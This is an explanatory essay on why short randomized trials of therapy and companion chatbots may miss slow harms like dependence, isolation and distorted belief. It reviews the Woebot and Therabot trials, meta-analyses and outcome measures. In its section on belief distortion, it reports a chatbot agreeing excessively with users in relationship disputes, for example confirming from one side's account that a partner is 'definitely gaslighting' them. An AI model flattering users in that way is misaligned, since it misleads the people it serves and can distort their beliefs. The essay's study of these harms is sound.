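# Why short randomized trials of conversational AI may miss dependence and delayed harms

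## Chatbots, randomized trials and harms that take time

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Many people now talk to chatbots about stress, grief, loneliness and quarrels at home, and researchers have run randomized trials to test whether these conversations help. Most of those trials last a few weeks and measure whether symptoms of depression or anxiety fall. The harms that critics fear most may take longer to appear. A person may come to depend on the chatbot, see less of other people, or grow sure of things that are false. How much we can learn about those harms from a good result in a short trial depends on the trial's design.

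### Kinds of chatbot, and who uses them

A therapy chatbot is a conversational program built to reduce symptoms of a mental health condition and tested for that effect. Early versions of Woebot and Wysa mostly followed decision trees (Bernaerts, 2026, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*). The newer Therabot, from Dartmouth College, writes its own replies with generative AI.

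Companies offer companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends, partners or characters. Character.AI users can choose from many invented personalities or write their own. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are meant for any task, from tax questions to code, and some users also talk to them about their personal problems.

People do not always use a product as these labels describe it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, asked 1,131 American users of Character.AI for their main reason for using it. Only 11.8% chose companionship, but 51% used terms like "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their chatbot in their own words.

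Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend a good deal on the question asked. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever used one for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts the shares for adults under 30 at 20% and 7%. Among Americans aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had at some time asked a chatbot for mental health advice, according to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*. Broader questions produce higher estimates. In autumn 2025, 37% of 2,000 people polled in Britain had used a chatbot to support their "mental health or wellbeing", according to the charity Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. Imagining the Digital Future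 Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts "AI companion users" at 27% of American adults online, but that figure includes anyone who had used a language model for amusement.

The surveys agree much more closely on which products people use. Of the chatbot users in the Mental Health UK poll, 66% had used a general-purpose assistant and 29% a program made for mental health, so roughly one British adult in nine had used a therapy chatbot. Of the Americans in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Bernaerts recruited 276 Belgians who already talked to chatbots about their mental health. Of these, 239 used ChatGPT, seven used Replika and two used Character.AI. They volunteered through open calls, so the exact shares mean little, but the gap between ChatGPT and the other two is very wide.

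Companion products still have many users. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) estimates that 110 companion platforms receive between 1.1 and 2.2 billion visits a month, though one user can account for hundreds of those visits. Young people report companionship most often. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used any kind of AI product as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

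A trial tests one product, so a finding about Therabot does not automatically apply to everyday use of ChatGPT.

### What a randomized trial does

In a randomized trial, researchers measure volunteers, randomly assign each one to the chatbot or to something else, and measure everyone again some weeks later. Random assignment spreads lonely people, hopeful people and people who were about to recover anyway roughly evenly across the groups. It also balances traits that nobody thought to record. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the assigned condition caused the difference.

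Unlike a randomized trial, a survey cannot show whether chatbot use causes loneliness. The young people in the Gallup study who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, but Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether chatbot use had led to loneliness or loneliness to chatbot use. The second possibility is called reverse causation. Zhang and colleagues face the same difficulty because their companionship users, who reported lower well-being, also tended to have fewer friends.

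A four-week experiment that measured emotional dependence directly shows both the strengths and the limits of random assignment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people with text. Random assignment made the groups alike, so the difference in talking time comes from the difference in chatbot.

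Fang and colleagues also found a more alarming result in the same experiment. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to stay beyond the five minutes, so random assignment did not protect this comparison. Long sessions may have made people lonely, or a bad month may have led them to spend longer with the chatbot.

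The choice of control group also matters. Across the whole sample, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the change of season could explain both declines, since everyone in the study had a chatbot. Ruling that out requires a control group without one. A waitlist control gets nothing during the trial and receives the product afterwards. This accounts for seasonal effects, but people who have just received a promising new app may feel better because they expect to, and the waitlist group has no such expectation. An active control does something else that takes similar effort, such as journaling or playing a game, and so comes closer to isolating the chatbot's own effect. A waitlist also makes slow harms harder to study, because once the waiting group gets the product, there is no comparison group left.

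Follow-up is measurement after the assigned period of use has ended. The Therabot trial, for instance, had four weeks of use and then four weeks of follow-up. Attrition is the loss of participants from a study's measurements. It is differential when one group loses more people than the other, and the randomly assigned groups may then no longer be comparable. For example, if the people whom a chatbot upset stop answering questionnaires, the remaining users will look contented.

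An effect size expresses the difference between groups in standard deviations (SD), the usual measure of how widely scores spread:

effect size = (average in the chatbot group − average in the control group) ÷ SD

Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues began with an average loneliness score of 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4 (SD 0.77). An effect of 0.5 SD would be a shift of about 0.4 points. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare trials that used different questionnaires. But a trial still establishes only a difference between averages, on one outcome, over one period, for the kind of people who signed up.

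### Dependence, isolation and belief distortion

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs to the point of distress or impaired functioning without it. An example is a man who has repeatedly tried and failed to stop talking to his chatbot at night and is now late for work. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey on chatbot support among people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, asks about similar problems, including whether respondents need AI to cope with some situations, find it hard to use less, and continue even when it interferes with sleep, work or relationships. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 24% of users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", but fondness alone does not meet the definition of dependence. Separation distress, the sadness a user reports when conversations with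 a chatbot end, is narrower. It may be one sign of dependence, but someone can feel it and still function well.

Isolation is a lack of contact with other people. A chatbot might cause it by taking the place of that contact, which is called social displacement. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center told a chatbot how depressed they really were, and added, "I put on a fake smile so my friends and family don't worry." The chatbot displaced a conversation only if that person would otherwise have told someone. Another respondent was isolated by poor health and relied on AI for social needs, so the isolation clearly came first. Isolation is different from loneliness, which is the feeling of being alone. A chatbot could ease loneliness while contact with other people declines, so Fang and colleagues measured the two separately.

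Belief distortion is a shift towards false or unduly certain beliefs through chatbot use. It ranges from inflated confidence to delusion, though the evidence for delusion so far consists largely of individual cases and chat logs. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a mild, everyday example. A user describes a quarrel, and the chatbot, having heard only one side, confirms the user's suspicion by agreeing that the partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. An automatic classifier detected such excessive agreement in 25% of the conversations in which people asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for relationship advice.

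However, that figure describes what the chatbot wrote, not its effect on readers' beliefs. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a related but narrower term, "reality distortion potential", for exchanges that limit a user's ability to perceive the world accurately, and applies it mainly to factual claims. The word "potential" is apt, because measuring an actual change in belief requires asking users what they believe before and after they talk to the chatbot.

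### How a sound trial can miss a harm

A trial with proper randomization, a sensible control group and honest analysis can still show no harm when the chatbot does cause harm. This can happen in five ways.

The harm may start after the trial ends. A person might use a chatbot casually for half a year, then make it a main confidant after a divorce. Of the 73 students Bernaerts surveyed, 56 had been talking to chatbots about their mental health for six months or longer, and in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 17% had been interacting with AI for three years or more. A four-week trial with newcomers covers only the start of a habit that lasts far longer for many people.

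A harm may also begin on the first day but build too slowly for a short trial to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot adds 0.01 SD of loneliness every week. After four weeks the groups would differ by 0.04 SD. A trial with about 980 people in two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.18 SD, so it would almost certainly miss this one. After a year at the same pace the difference would be 0.52 SD, which most psychologists would call substantial. Whether any real effect grows like this is unknown. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had used Character.AI for longer used it more intensely, which would fit a habit that reinforces itself but would fit equally well if less enthusiastic users had quit. OpenAI's paper on the ChatGPT experiment, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), acknowledges that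 meaningful changes "may require longer periods of study".

Some harms appear only when use stops. Dependence is partly a matter of what happens without the chatbot, which a trial cannot observe if everyone in the chatbot group still has access at the last measurement. Occasionally a company ends access by withdrawing a product. In January 2026 Slingshot AI withdrew Ash, an app for emotional well-being, from the British market, and Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, surveyed former users. They found emotional distress at the loss in 43 of 272 written comments. This is weak evidence of dependence. Only 5.3% of those invited replied, they had been heavier users than the rest, and most of the researchers worked for Slingshot. People may also grieve for a useful free service without having depended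 on it in an unhealthy way. But a trial in which access never ended could not have produced even this weak evidence. Taking one product away also doesn't guarantee abstinence, since 27% of the former Ash users named general-purpose AI as their main support afterwards.

A trial can also miss a harm because it affects too few people. If a chatbot causes a crisis in one user in a thousand, a trial with 490 people in the chatbot group has about a 61% chance of including no such case. Averages can hide less severe harms. If 2% of users get worse by a full SD while everyone else stays the same, the group's average moves by 0.02 SD. OpenAI had a similar problem with its usage data, where emotionally expressive conversations were concentrated in a small group of users and could be missed in overall trends.

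Trials also sometimes miss a harm because they don't measure it. A questionnaire about low mood and poor sleep, for example, won't show that a participant has stopped phoning their sister. Measuring one outcome can't replace measuring another, because they can move in opposite directions. With time spent chatting held constant, the people whom Fang and colleagues assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot. If the trial had measured only one of these outcomes, that choice would have determined whether personal conversations looked better or worse than open-ended ones.

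A longer trial would solve only some of these problems. It can catch harms that start late or build slowly, and it can leave room for a period without the chatbot. Detecting rare harms mainly requires more participants, so following the same few hundred people for another eleven months would help only a little. Extra time doesn't help detect a harm that no questionnaire covers. More people also drop out of longer studies.

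None of these gaps is evidence that chatbots cause dependence, isolation or false beliefs. The same gaps would also hide slow benefits, such as gaining the confidence to join a choir eight months later. When a trial finds no harm, the result is meaningful evidence against a harm only if the trial's design would have detected one of the size people fear.

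## Reading the existing trials of mental health chatbots

The effects a chatbot trial could have detected depend on how long it lasted, what the comparison group did, who took part and what the researchers measured. A small, early trial of Woebot is a simple example.

### Woebot, 2017

For *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 from a university community who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. For two weeks, 34 had short conversations with the chatbot Woebot, which taught ideas from cognitive behavioral therapy, a treatment that works on habits of thought and behavior. The other 36 received a link to a government e-book on depression in college students. The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-question form that covers the previous two weeks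 and gives a score from 0 to 27. At the end, after adjustment for starting scores, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 and the e-book group 13.7, an effect size of 0.44 SD. The groups did not differ on anxiety.

Giving the control group an e-book made this a tougher comparison than a waitlist, because everybody received something, but the comparison was still uneven. Woebot sent its users a personal message every day or two, and they averaged 12 conversations with it, while the researchers had only an informal idea of how much of the e-book anyone read. The CBT lessons may have lifted people's mood, but so may being asked regularly how they felt. The last questionnaire came two to three weeks after the first, so the trial could not detect habits that take months to form.

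### Therabot, 2025

Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of the chatbot Therabot in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Dartmouth center where the team works, they recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and some had more than one of these. The team randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. For four weeks, the app prompted users every day to talk. For the next four weeks, users kept the app but received no prompts.

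That second month counts as the trial's follow-up, but users could still open Therabot whenever they liked, so the researchers never observed how people managed without it.

*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent commentary on the trial from the National Elf Service, gives the results by condition. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | At four weeks | At eight weeks |
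|---|---|---|
| Depression: average fall in PHQ-9 score | Therabot 6.1 points, waitlist 2.6 | Therabot 7.9 points, waitlist 4.2 |
| Generalized anxiety: effect size | 0.84 SD (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 SD (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Concern about weight: effect size | 0.82 SD (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 SD (0.07 to 1.18) |

These are large effects for four weeks of conversation with a program. They are smaller than the figures in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, which reported average falls of 51% in depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. Those percentages describe the Therabot group alone. The waitlist group also improved, by 4.2 PHQ-9 points over eight weeks, so a little over half of the Therabot group's 7.9-point improvement would probably have happened anyway. Heinz's team treats a fall of five points as large enough to matter to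 a patient. The average Therabot user improved by more than that, but the difference between the groups was smaller, at 3.5 points after four weeks and 3.7 after eight. An average difference of that size can still mean that many more people improved by at least five points with Therabot than without it.

Of the participants assigned to Therabot, 95% tried it. They sent an average of 260 messages, with a range from one to 1,557, and spent an average of about six hours with it. They also rated their working bond with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, told Dartmouth that the team had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". A bond like this usually helps in therapy, but it could also be how dependence starts. The trial's main outcomes were symptoms, bond, use and satisfaction,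 which are not enough to distinguish a helpful bond from the start of dependence.

Therabot offered a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line when it detected signs of suicidal thinking. Trained staff also read every reply after the chatbot had sent it. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. These safeguards are reassuring about the trial, but its results describe Therabot with clinical supervision, which few people who download a chatbot app have. Heinz said that no generative chatbot was ready to run "fully autonomously" in mental health care, and in August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, according to Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026).

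About 60% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and all had answered an advertisement for a study of an AI therapist. About 27% were already receiving other treatment. Seven people left the study, very few for a trial of an app.

### What the pooled trials add

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* is a 2025 meta-analysis by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that surveyed Character.AI users. It combined the results of 14 randomized trials of chatbots that generate at least some of their own replies, and found an average benefit of 0.30 SD on symptoms such as depression, anxiety and stress. The paper gives the total sample as 6,314, but the samples it lists for the 14 trials add up to 2,375. The larger figure probably counts many people more than once, because most trials reported several outcomes.

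The 14 trials were short, and half of them lasted two weeks or less.

| Length of use | Trials | Participants | What the chatbots were for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1 | 417 | A conversation with Replika, to see its effect on mood |
| 4 days | 1 | 79 | Building resilience |
| About 1 week | 3 | 345 | Depressive symptoms; mindfulness; anxiety about speaking English |
| 2 weeks | 2 | 179 | Anxiety and depression in Hong Kong parents; questions before knee surgery |
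| 3 weeks | 1 | 247 | Emotional support and CBT exercises |
| 4 weeks | 3 | 259 | Anxiety and depression; anxiety before an anesthetic |
| 6 weeks | 2 | 639 | Anxiety and depression; an English course |
| 8 weeks | 1 | 210 | Therabot, including the four weeks without prompts |

The average of 0.30 SD comes with two intervals, and they are easy to confuse. The 95% confidence interval, 0.004 to 0.59, is about the average effect across trials like these. It only just excludes zero. The 95% prediction interval, −0.85 to 1.67, is about the true effect we should expect in the next similar trial. It is much wider because trials differ from one another in how well their chatbots work, and not only through chance. Roughly:

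prediction interval = average ± 2 × √(variance of the true effects + squared standard error of the average)

The meta-analysis estimates the variance of the true effects at about 0.37 and the standard error at 0.14. These give a range of −0.95 to 1.55, close to the published one. On a PHQ-9 with an SD of six points, the published interval would run from five points worse than the control group to ten points better. If true effects follow a bell curve with this average and spread, about three in ten would fall below zero.

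A chatbot can show a negative effect in a trial without harming anyone, because the control may have helped more. Most of the comparisons in the meta-analysis used an active control, which in one trial was a nurse hotline. The trials also varied widely, and results from English lessons have little bearing on a depression trial. But even for depression alone, where the average effect was 0.49 SD, the prediction interval ran from −0.51 to 1.54. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular new chatbot will work, and it would be a mistake to treat Therabot's result as typical.

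The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues is even weaker evidence about slow harms. Of its 44 effect sizes, 37 came from trials with no follow-up, and just one concerned loneliness. They judged none of the 14 trials to be at low risk of bias. They also found that socially oriented chatbots, which mainly offer company or emotional support, had an average effect of 0.77 SD, while chatbots built for specific tasks had almost none. This contrast rests on few trials, but it is worrying if it holds up, because critics think a warm and companionable manner could also make people dependent.

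Other meta-analyses also find that chatbots relieve depression in the short run. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, pooled 29 trials of CBT chatbots and found a benefit of 0.55 SD for depression and 0.26 SD for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports a benefit of 0.40 SD for depression across ten studies and almost none for anxiety. Reviews like these draw partly on the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, some short-run relief from depression seems fairly well established.

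### Do longer trials find something different?

*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) grouped 15 studies by length. For rule-based chatbots, which follow prewritten paths, the benefit for depression was 0.04 SD in studies shorter than four weeks, 0.38 SD at four to eight weeks and 0.44 SD at eight weeks or more. For chatbots built on language models, the benefits were 0.25, 0.50 and 0.37 SD, but the first two figures each came from a single study and the third from two. For anxiety, the benefit of language-model chatbots was smaller in longer studies, falling from 0.82 to 0.55 to 0.52 SD, but the last two figures each came from a single study.

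The rule-based figures don't establish that the benefit builds up over time, because the longer studies tested different products on different people, and nobody randomly assigned the length. When Du and colleagues related the effect directly to the number of days, they found no significant relationship. Their "long-term" category also begins at only eight weeks, and they excluded anything longer than 26 weeks, reasoning that changing technology and outside events would blur the result. That rule is defensible for a review of symptom relief, but it excludes the studies that would be most useful for detecting slow harms.

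Some trials have lasted three months or more, mostly of older chatbots. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) covers 14 earlier reviews and lists a handful of studies lasting 12 to 16 weeks and one lasting between three months and a year. The review that included the longest study found no significant long-term effects. In the trials that Gong and colleagues pooled, people used the chatbot for between one and 16 weeks. Only four of those trials measured people at three months or later, and they showed a benefit for depression of 0.28 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.74. Four trials are too few to show whether the benefit lasts, and they measured symptoms rather than dependence.

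One trial shows how a longer study can go wrong. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week trial that offered the chatbot Wysa to patients waiting for talking therapy in the National Health Service and compared them with a waitlist group. Both groups received ordinary care as it became available, about six therapy sessions on average. Depression scores fell by 2.6 points in both groups.

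This is weak evidence that Wysa had no effect, good or bad, because the team randomized only 76 of the 480 people it had planned to recruit, and analyzed 46. After adjustment for starting scores, the confidence interval ran from 2.8 points in Wysa's favor to 3.4 points against it. Therabot's advantage on the same questionnaire was 3.5 points at four weeks, so the Wysa trial could have missed a harm nearly that large, or a benefit about four fifths as large. Recruitment was a problem as well as the study's length. Late approvals and a fixed funding deadline cut the recruitment period from seven months to four and a half, and only 99 of the 625 patients the team invited agreed to take part.

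### Waitlist or active control

Scores in Therabot's waitlist group fell by 4.2 points over eight weeks without the chatbot, which shows why a trial needs a control group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used a chatbot built for mental health, and last measured them at ten weeks, but had no control group. Any improvement in these users may be partly a bad spell easing on its own.

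A waitlist solves that problem but not the problem of expectation. In the Therabot trial, everyone knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Therabot's users also had daily prompts, and some heard from staff. The team tried to keep its own contact with the two groups similar, but the waitlist group had nothing comparable to a month of conversation. People on a waitlist may also put off looking for other help because they know help is coming. If so, they do worse than they would have done outside the trial, which makes the chatbot look more effective than it is. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health itself calls for an active control in future research.

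It is unclear how much waitlists inflate the results of chatbot trials. For anxiety, Gong and colleagues found a larger benefit against passive controls such as waitlists (0.28 SD) than against active ones (0.18 SD). For depression, the benefit was smaller against passive controls (0.49 SD) than against active ones (0.60 SD). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found no reliable difference either. Part of the problem is that "active" controls include everything from a leaflet to routine medical care. There are strong theoretical reasons to expect inflation, but the evidence doesn't support subtracting a fixed amount from every waitlist result.

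The questions a trial can answer depend on what its active control group does. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports a later four-week trial in which Woebot was noninferior to a clinician-led CBT group, meaning it was not worse by more than an agreed margin. This comparison is demanding, and useful for a clinic deciding what to offer. It would be less useful for studying isolation, because a weekly group brings people into contact with one another and could make any chatbot look isolating.

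In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) asked 44 adults to complete nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, a therapy chatbot, and 60 adults to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Another 43 received nothing. PHQ-9 depression scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than in the group that received nothing. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being.

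The trial found no clear difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT, though the confidence interval for the difference on the PHQ-9 ranged from 0.46 SD in ChatMind's favor to 0.39 SD in ChatGPT's. It therefore did not show that a chatbot designed for therapy works better than a general-purpose one. The group that received nothing is more useful for detecting harm. If both chatbots increased dependence by the same small amount, comparing them would show no difference, and a reader might mistake that for safety. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot study with 45 students, has a similar three-way design, with a therapy-skills chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot and a static web page. The web page gives the third group something to do that doesn't involve conversation.

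Few trials have tested general-purpose assistants, even though these are the chatbots most people use. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 studies published up to March 2026. In 37, researchers gave the models invented cases or simulations, and in 22 they used existing records. Only seven involved live use or newly collected data. The reviewers concluded that the evidence does not support routine unsupervised use. They excluded self-help outside clinical care, so the review largely does not cover someone talking to ChatGPT at home about a divorce.

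The other drawback of a waitlist is that the comparison ends once the waiting group gets the product, which matters more the longer the study runs. Kuta's team gave everyone access to ChatMind after three weeks, so from then on they could compare only people who had started early with people who had started three weeks later. The imaginary chatbot that adds 0.01 SD of loneliness every week would produce a difference of 0.03 SD between the groups at week three. By week 52 the early starters would have gained 0.52 SD and the late starters 0.49 SD. The difference would still be 0.03 SD, so comparing the groups would not reveal the substantial harm to both. If the harm leveled off after a few months, even that small difference would disappear.

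A long study therefore needs a control group that goes without the product for the whole period. Withholding help from depressed people for a year would be hard to justify, which is largely why researchers like waitlists. One way around this is to let the control group continue receiving ordinary care, as in the Wysa trial. Researchers could also offer the control group different help, such as a structured journaling program, and let them keep it.

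### The case for short trials

Researchers have good reasons to run short trials. Depression and anxiety can change within weeks, and the PHQ-9 covers only the previous two weeks. Nearly all of the difference between the Therabot and waitlist groups at eight weeks had already appeared by week four. A month is about the right length for testing whether a chatbot relieves depression in the short term. A short trial also limits participants' exposure to a product that may harm them, and it makes close supervision affordable. Staff could read every Therabot reply for eight weeks, but doing so for a year would cost far more.

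People also need treatment urgently. According to figures collected by Kuta and colleagues, fewer than half of adults with a mental illness receive any treatment, even in rich countries. Only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries receive minimally adequate treatment, and 8% in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Waits for treatment average more than three months. In the United States there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, Jacobson told Dartmouth, and almost three quarters of the people assigned to Therabot were receiving no other treatment. A delay of several years while researchers studied rare or distant harms would have kept those people waiting longer for help.

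People also wouldn't wait for the results of longer trials. They already talk to ChatGPT about their problems, and companies already sell apps marketed as AI therapists. If researchers insisted on year-long trials or none, the public would have only advertising and anecdotes in the meantime. The products change quickly too. The ChatGPT group in Kuta's trial mostly talked to GPT-4o, a model that was already old when the results came out in April 2026. A year-long trial runs a greater risk of testing a product that nobody uses by the time the results are published.

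I have no good rebuttal to these points as a defense of running short trials, but they do not show that a product is safe to use for years.

People with no other care stand to gain the most from a chatbot in the short term, and they also have the least reason to stop using it after week four. They are likely to become the long-term users these trials never followed.

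## Choosing outcomes that can register dependence, isolation and false belief

Following those users for years would reveal little about dependence if researchers asked them only about their symptoms. Most chatbot trials rely on a few short self-report questionnaires. The PHQ-9, which both the Woebot and Therabot trials used, covers low mood, loss of interest, sleep, energy, appetite, self-worth, concentration, slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of death or self-harm. The GAD-7 measures how often someone has symptoms of anxiety, such as being unable to stop worrying. The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures feelings such as being left out or having nobody to turn to.

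A hypothetical participant, Carla, joins an eight-week trial with a PHQ-9 score of 16 and a GAD-7 score of 13. She starts talking to the chatbot in bed whenever she can't sleep. It calms her, and by week eight her scores are 8 and 7. She sleeps better and worries less, so the improvement is real. But she now spends two hours a night with the chatbot, has twice tried to cut down and failed, and panicked when the app stopped working one evening. She no longer calls the friend she used to ring when she felt low. Even her loneliness score may improve, because one statement on the UCLA form is "I can find companionship when I want it", and the chatbot now offers her companionship at any hour of the night.

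The trial would count Carla as a success. She may think the trade-off was worthwhile, and she may be right, but readers of the results could not judge that because the trial measured only what she gained.

### What trials have measured

*Evaluating Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Jabir, Martinengo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 32 studies published before ChatGPT came out, which used 203 outcome measures in total. Four of the measures concerned social functioning and four concerned adverse events, and none of the review's clinical categories was for dependence on the chatbot. About 84% of the measures were self-report questionnaires. For more than half of the measures, the studies cited no evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Almost three quarters appeared in only one study, which makes it hard to compare results.

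Another 75 measures concerned the user's experience, such as satisfaction or time spent with the chatbot. These are useful for improving a product but are poor evidence that it is safe. Duggan, Parry and colleagues (2014), in *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*, describe the Cambridge-Somerville trial, which randomly assigned delinquent boys to five years of supportive counseling or to the usual services. The boys and their parents said they appreciated the counselors' help. Thirty years after the trial ended, 59% of the matched pairs showed no difference. In the pairs that differed, the counseled group did worse, with higher rates of death, mental disorder, alcoholism and reoffending. Although chatbots differ from counselors, the trial is a strong reason not to treat users' gratitude as proof of benefit.

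Adverse event reports are meant to catch harms that the questionnaires don't cover. Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, examined 23 completed trials of apps, websites and virtual reality programs. Six (26%) reported that adverse events had occurred, seven reported none, two called the question not applicable, and eight did not address it in their main results. Hall, Gómez Bergin and Rennick-Egglestone (2024), in *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*, described the 26% as the share of trials that reported the number of adverse events. That is slightly unfair to the seven trials that reported none, because they also gave a number.

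A report of no adverse events is informative only if researchers looked for them, and only eight of the 23 trials explained how they monitored adverse events. Some trials that reported none listed reasons for dropping out that would have counted as adverse events in other trials. Few trials examined whether the events were related to the program. Gómez Bergin and colleagues counted four in their summary, which is the 17% that Hall and colleagues cite, but five in their detailed results.

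Newer reviews, which focus on chatbots, find little improvement. In *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (2025), no study reported a serious adverse event directly attributable to a chatbot, but many did not report on adverse events at all. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (2026) covers 20 studies, and only three mentioned potential harms, even briefly. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) partly explains why few of the older studies made safety a main outcome. Scripted chatbots were unlikely to produce unexpected, harmful replies. That reasoning doesn't apply to chatbots that write their own replies, and people could still become unable to stop using a chatbot whose script is harmless.

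Many trials also monitor the wrong events. Duggan and colleagues found that trials of psychological treatments used definitions of adverse events taken from drug research. Among the trial plans that listed adverse events, 39% included birth defects, while only a few mentioned self-harm or distress. Nothing that happened to Carla would count as an adverse event on such a list.

When researchers do record relevant events in both groups, the comparison can be decisive. In 2012, a committee monitoring a British trial of a psychological treatment for personality disorder noticed more overdoses, self-harm and suicide attempts in the treated group. The committee could not have concluded much from any single case, because people with personality disorder sometimes do these things without treatment. But the difference between the groups worried the trial's overseers enough that they stopped recruitment.

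### Measuring dependence

The four-week ChatGPT experiment by Fang and colleagues measured dependence with two questionnaires. The team adapted the first, on craving, from a scale about dependence on other people. The second, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, covers excessive and compulsive use that impairs other parts of life. Participants first answered both after a week, because the questions made little sense before they had used the chatbot. Any dependence that developed during that week therefore became part of the starting score.

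Trials that include a group without a chatbot have a further problem, because people in that group can't say how much they crave a chatbot they were never given. Researchers could instead ask everyone about "the program or activity you were given", to find out whether people miss a chatbot more than others miss, for example, a journal. They should also ask about chatbots in general, since many people in the control group will be using ChatGPT anyway.

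Many dependence scales combine different things. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and compared the questions with what the researchers said they were measuring. One scale included "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". Agreeing with the first suggests a loss of control and with the second, affection, but someone could agree with the third simply because ChatGPT is good at finding information. If researchers add up the answers, someone who happily uses ChatGPT and someone who can't stop may get the same score. Of six studies that aimed to examine psychological and emotional dependence, Dagnino and colleagues judged that only one used questions mainly about that. Another study in the review took some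 of its questions from a scale for addiction to fast food.

Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, compared ten scales for dependence, attachment and problematic use. Most had good internal consistency, meaning that people who agree with one question tend to agree with the others. Consistency is easy to achieve, though, and a perfectly consistent scale could be measuring only enthusiasm. There was much less evidence on whether high scorers have problems later, whether the questions mean the same thing in different countries, and whether the scales distinguish dependence from attachment or ordinary reliance. Yan selected and judged the studies alone and kept no full record of the search, but a review by Dagnino and three colleagues, who registered their plan in advance, found much the same confusion.

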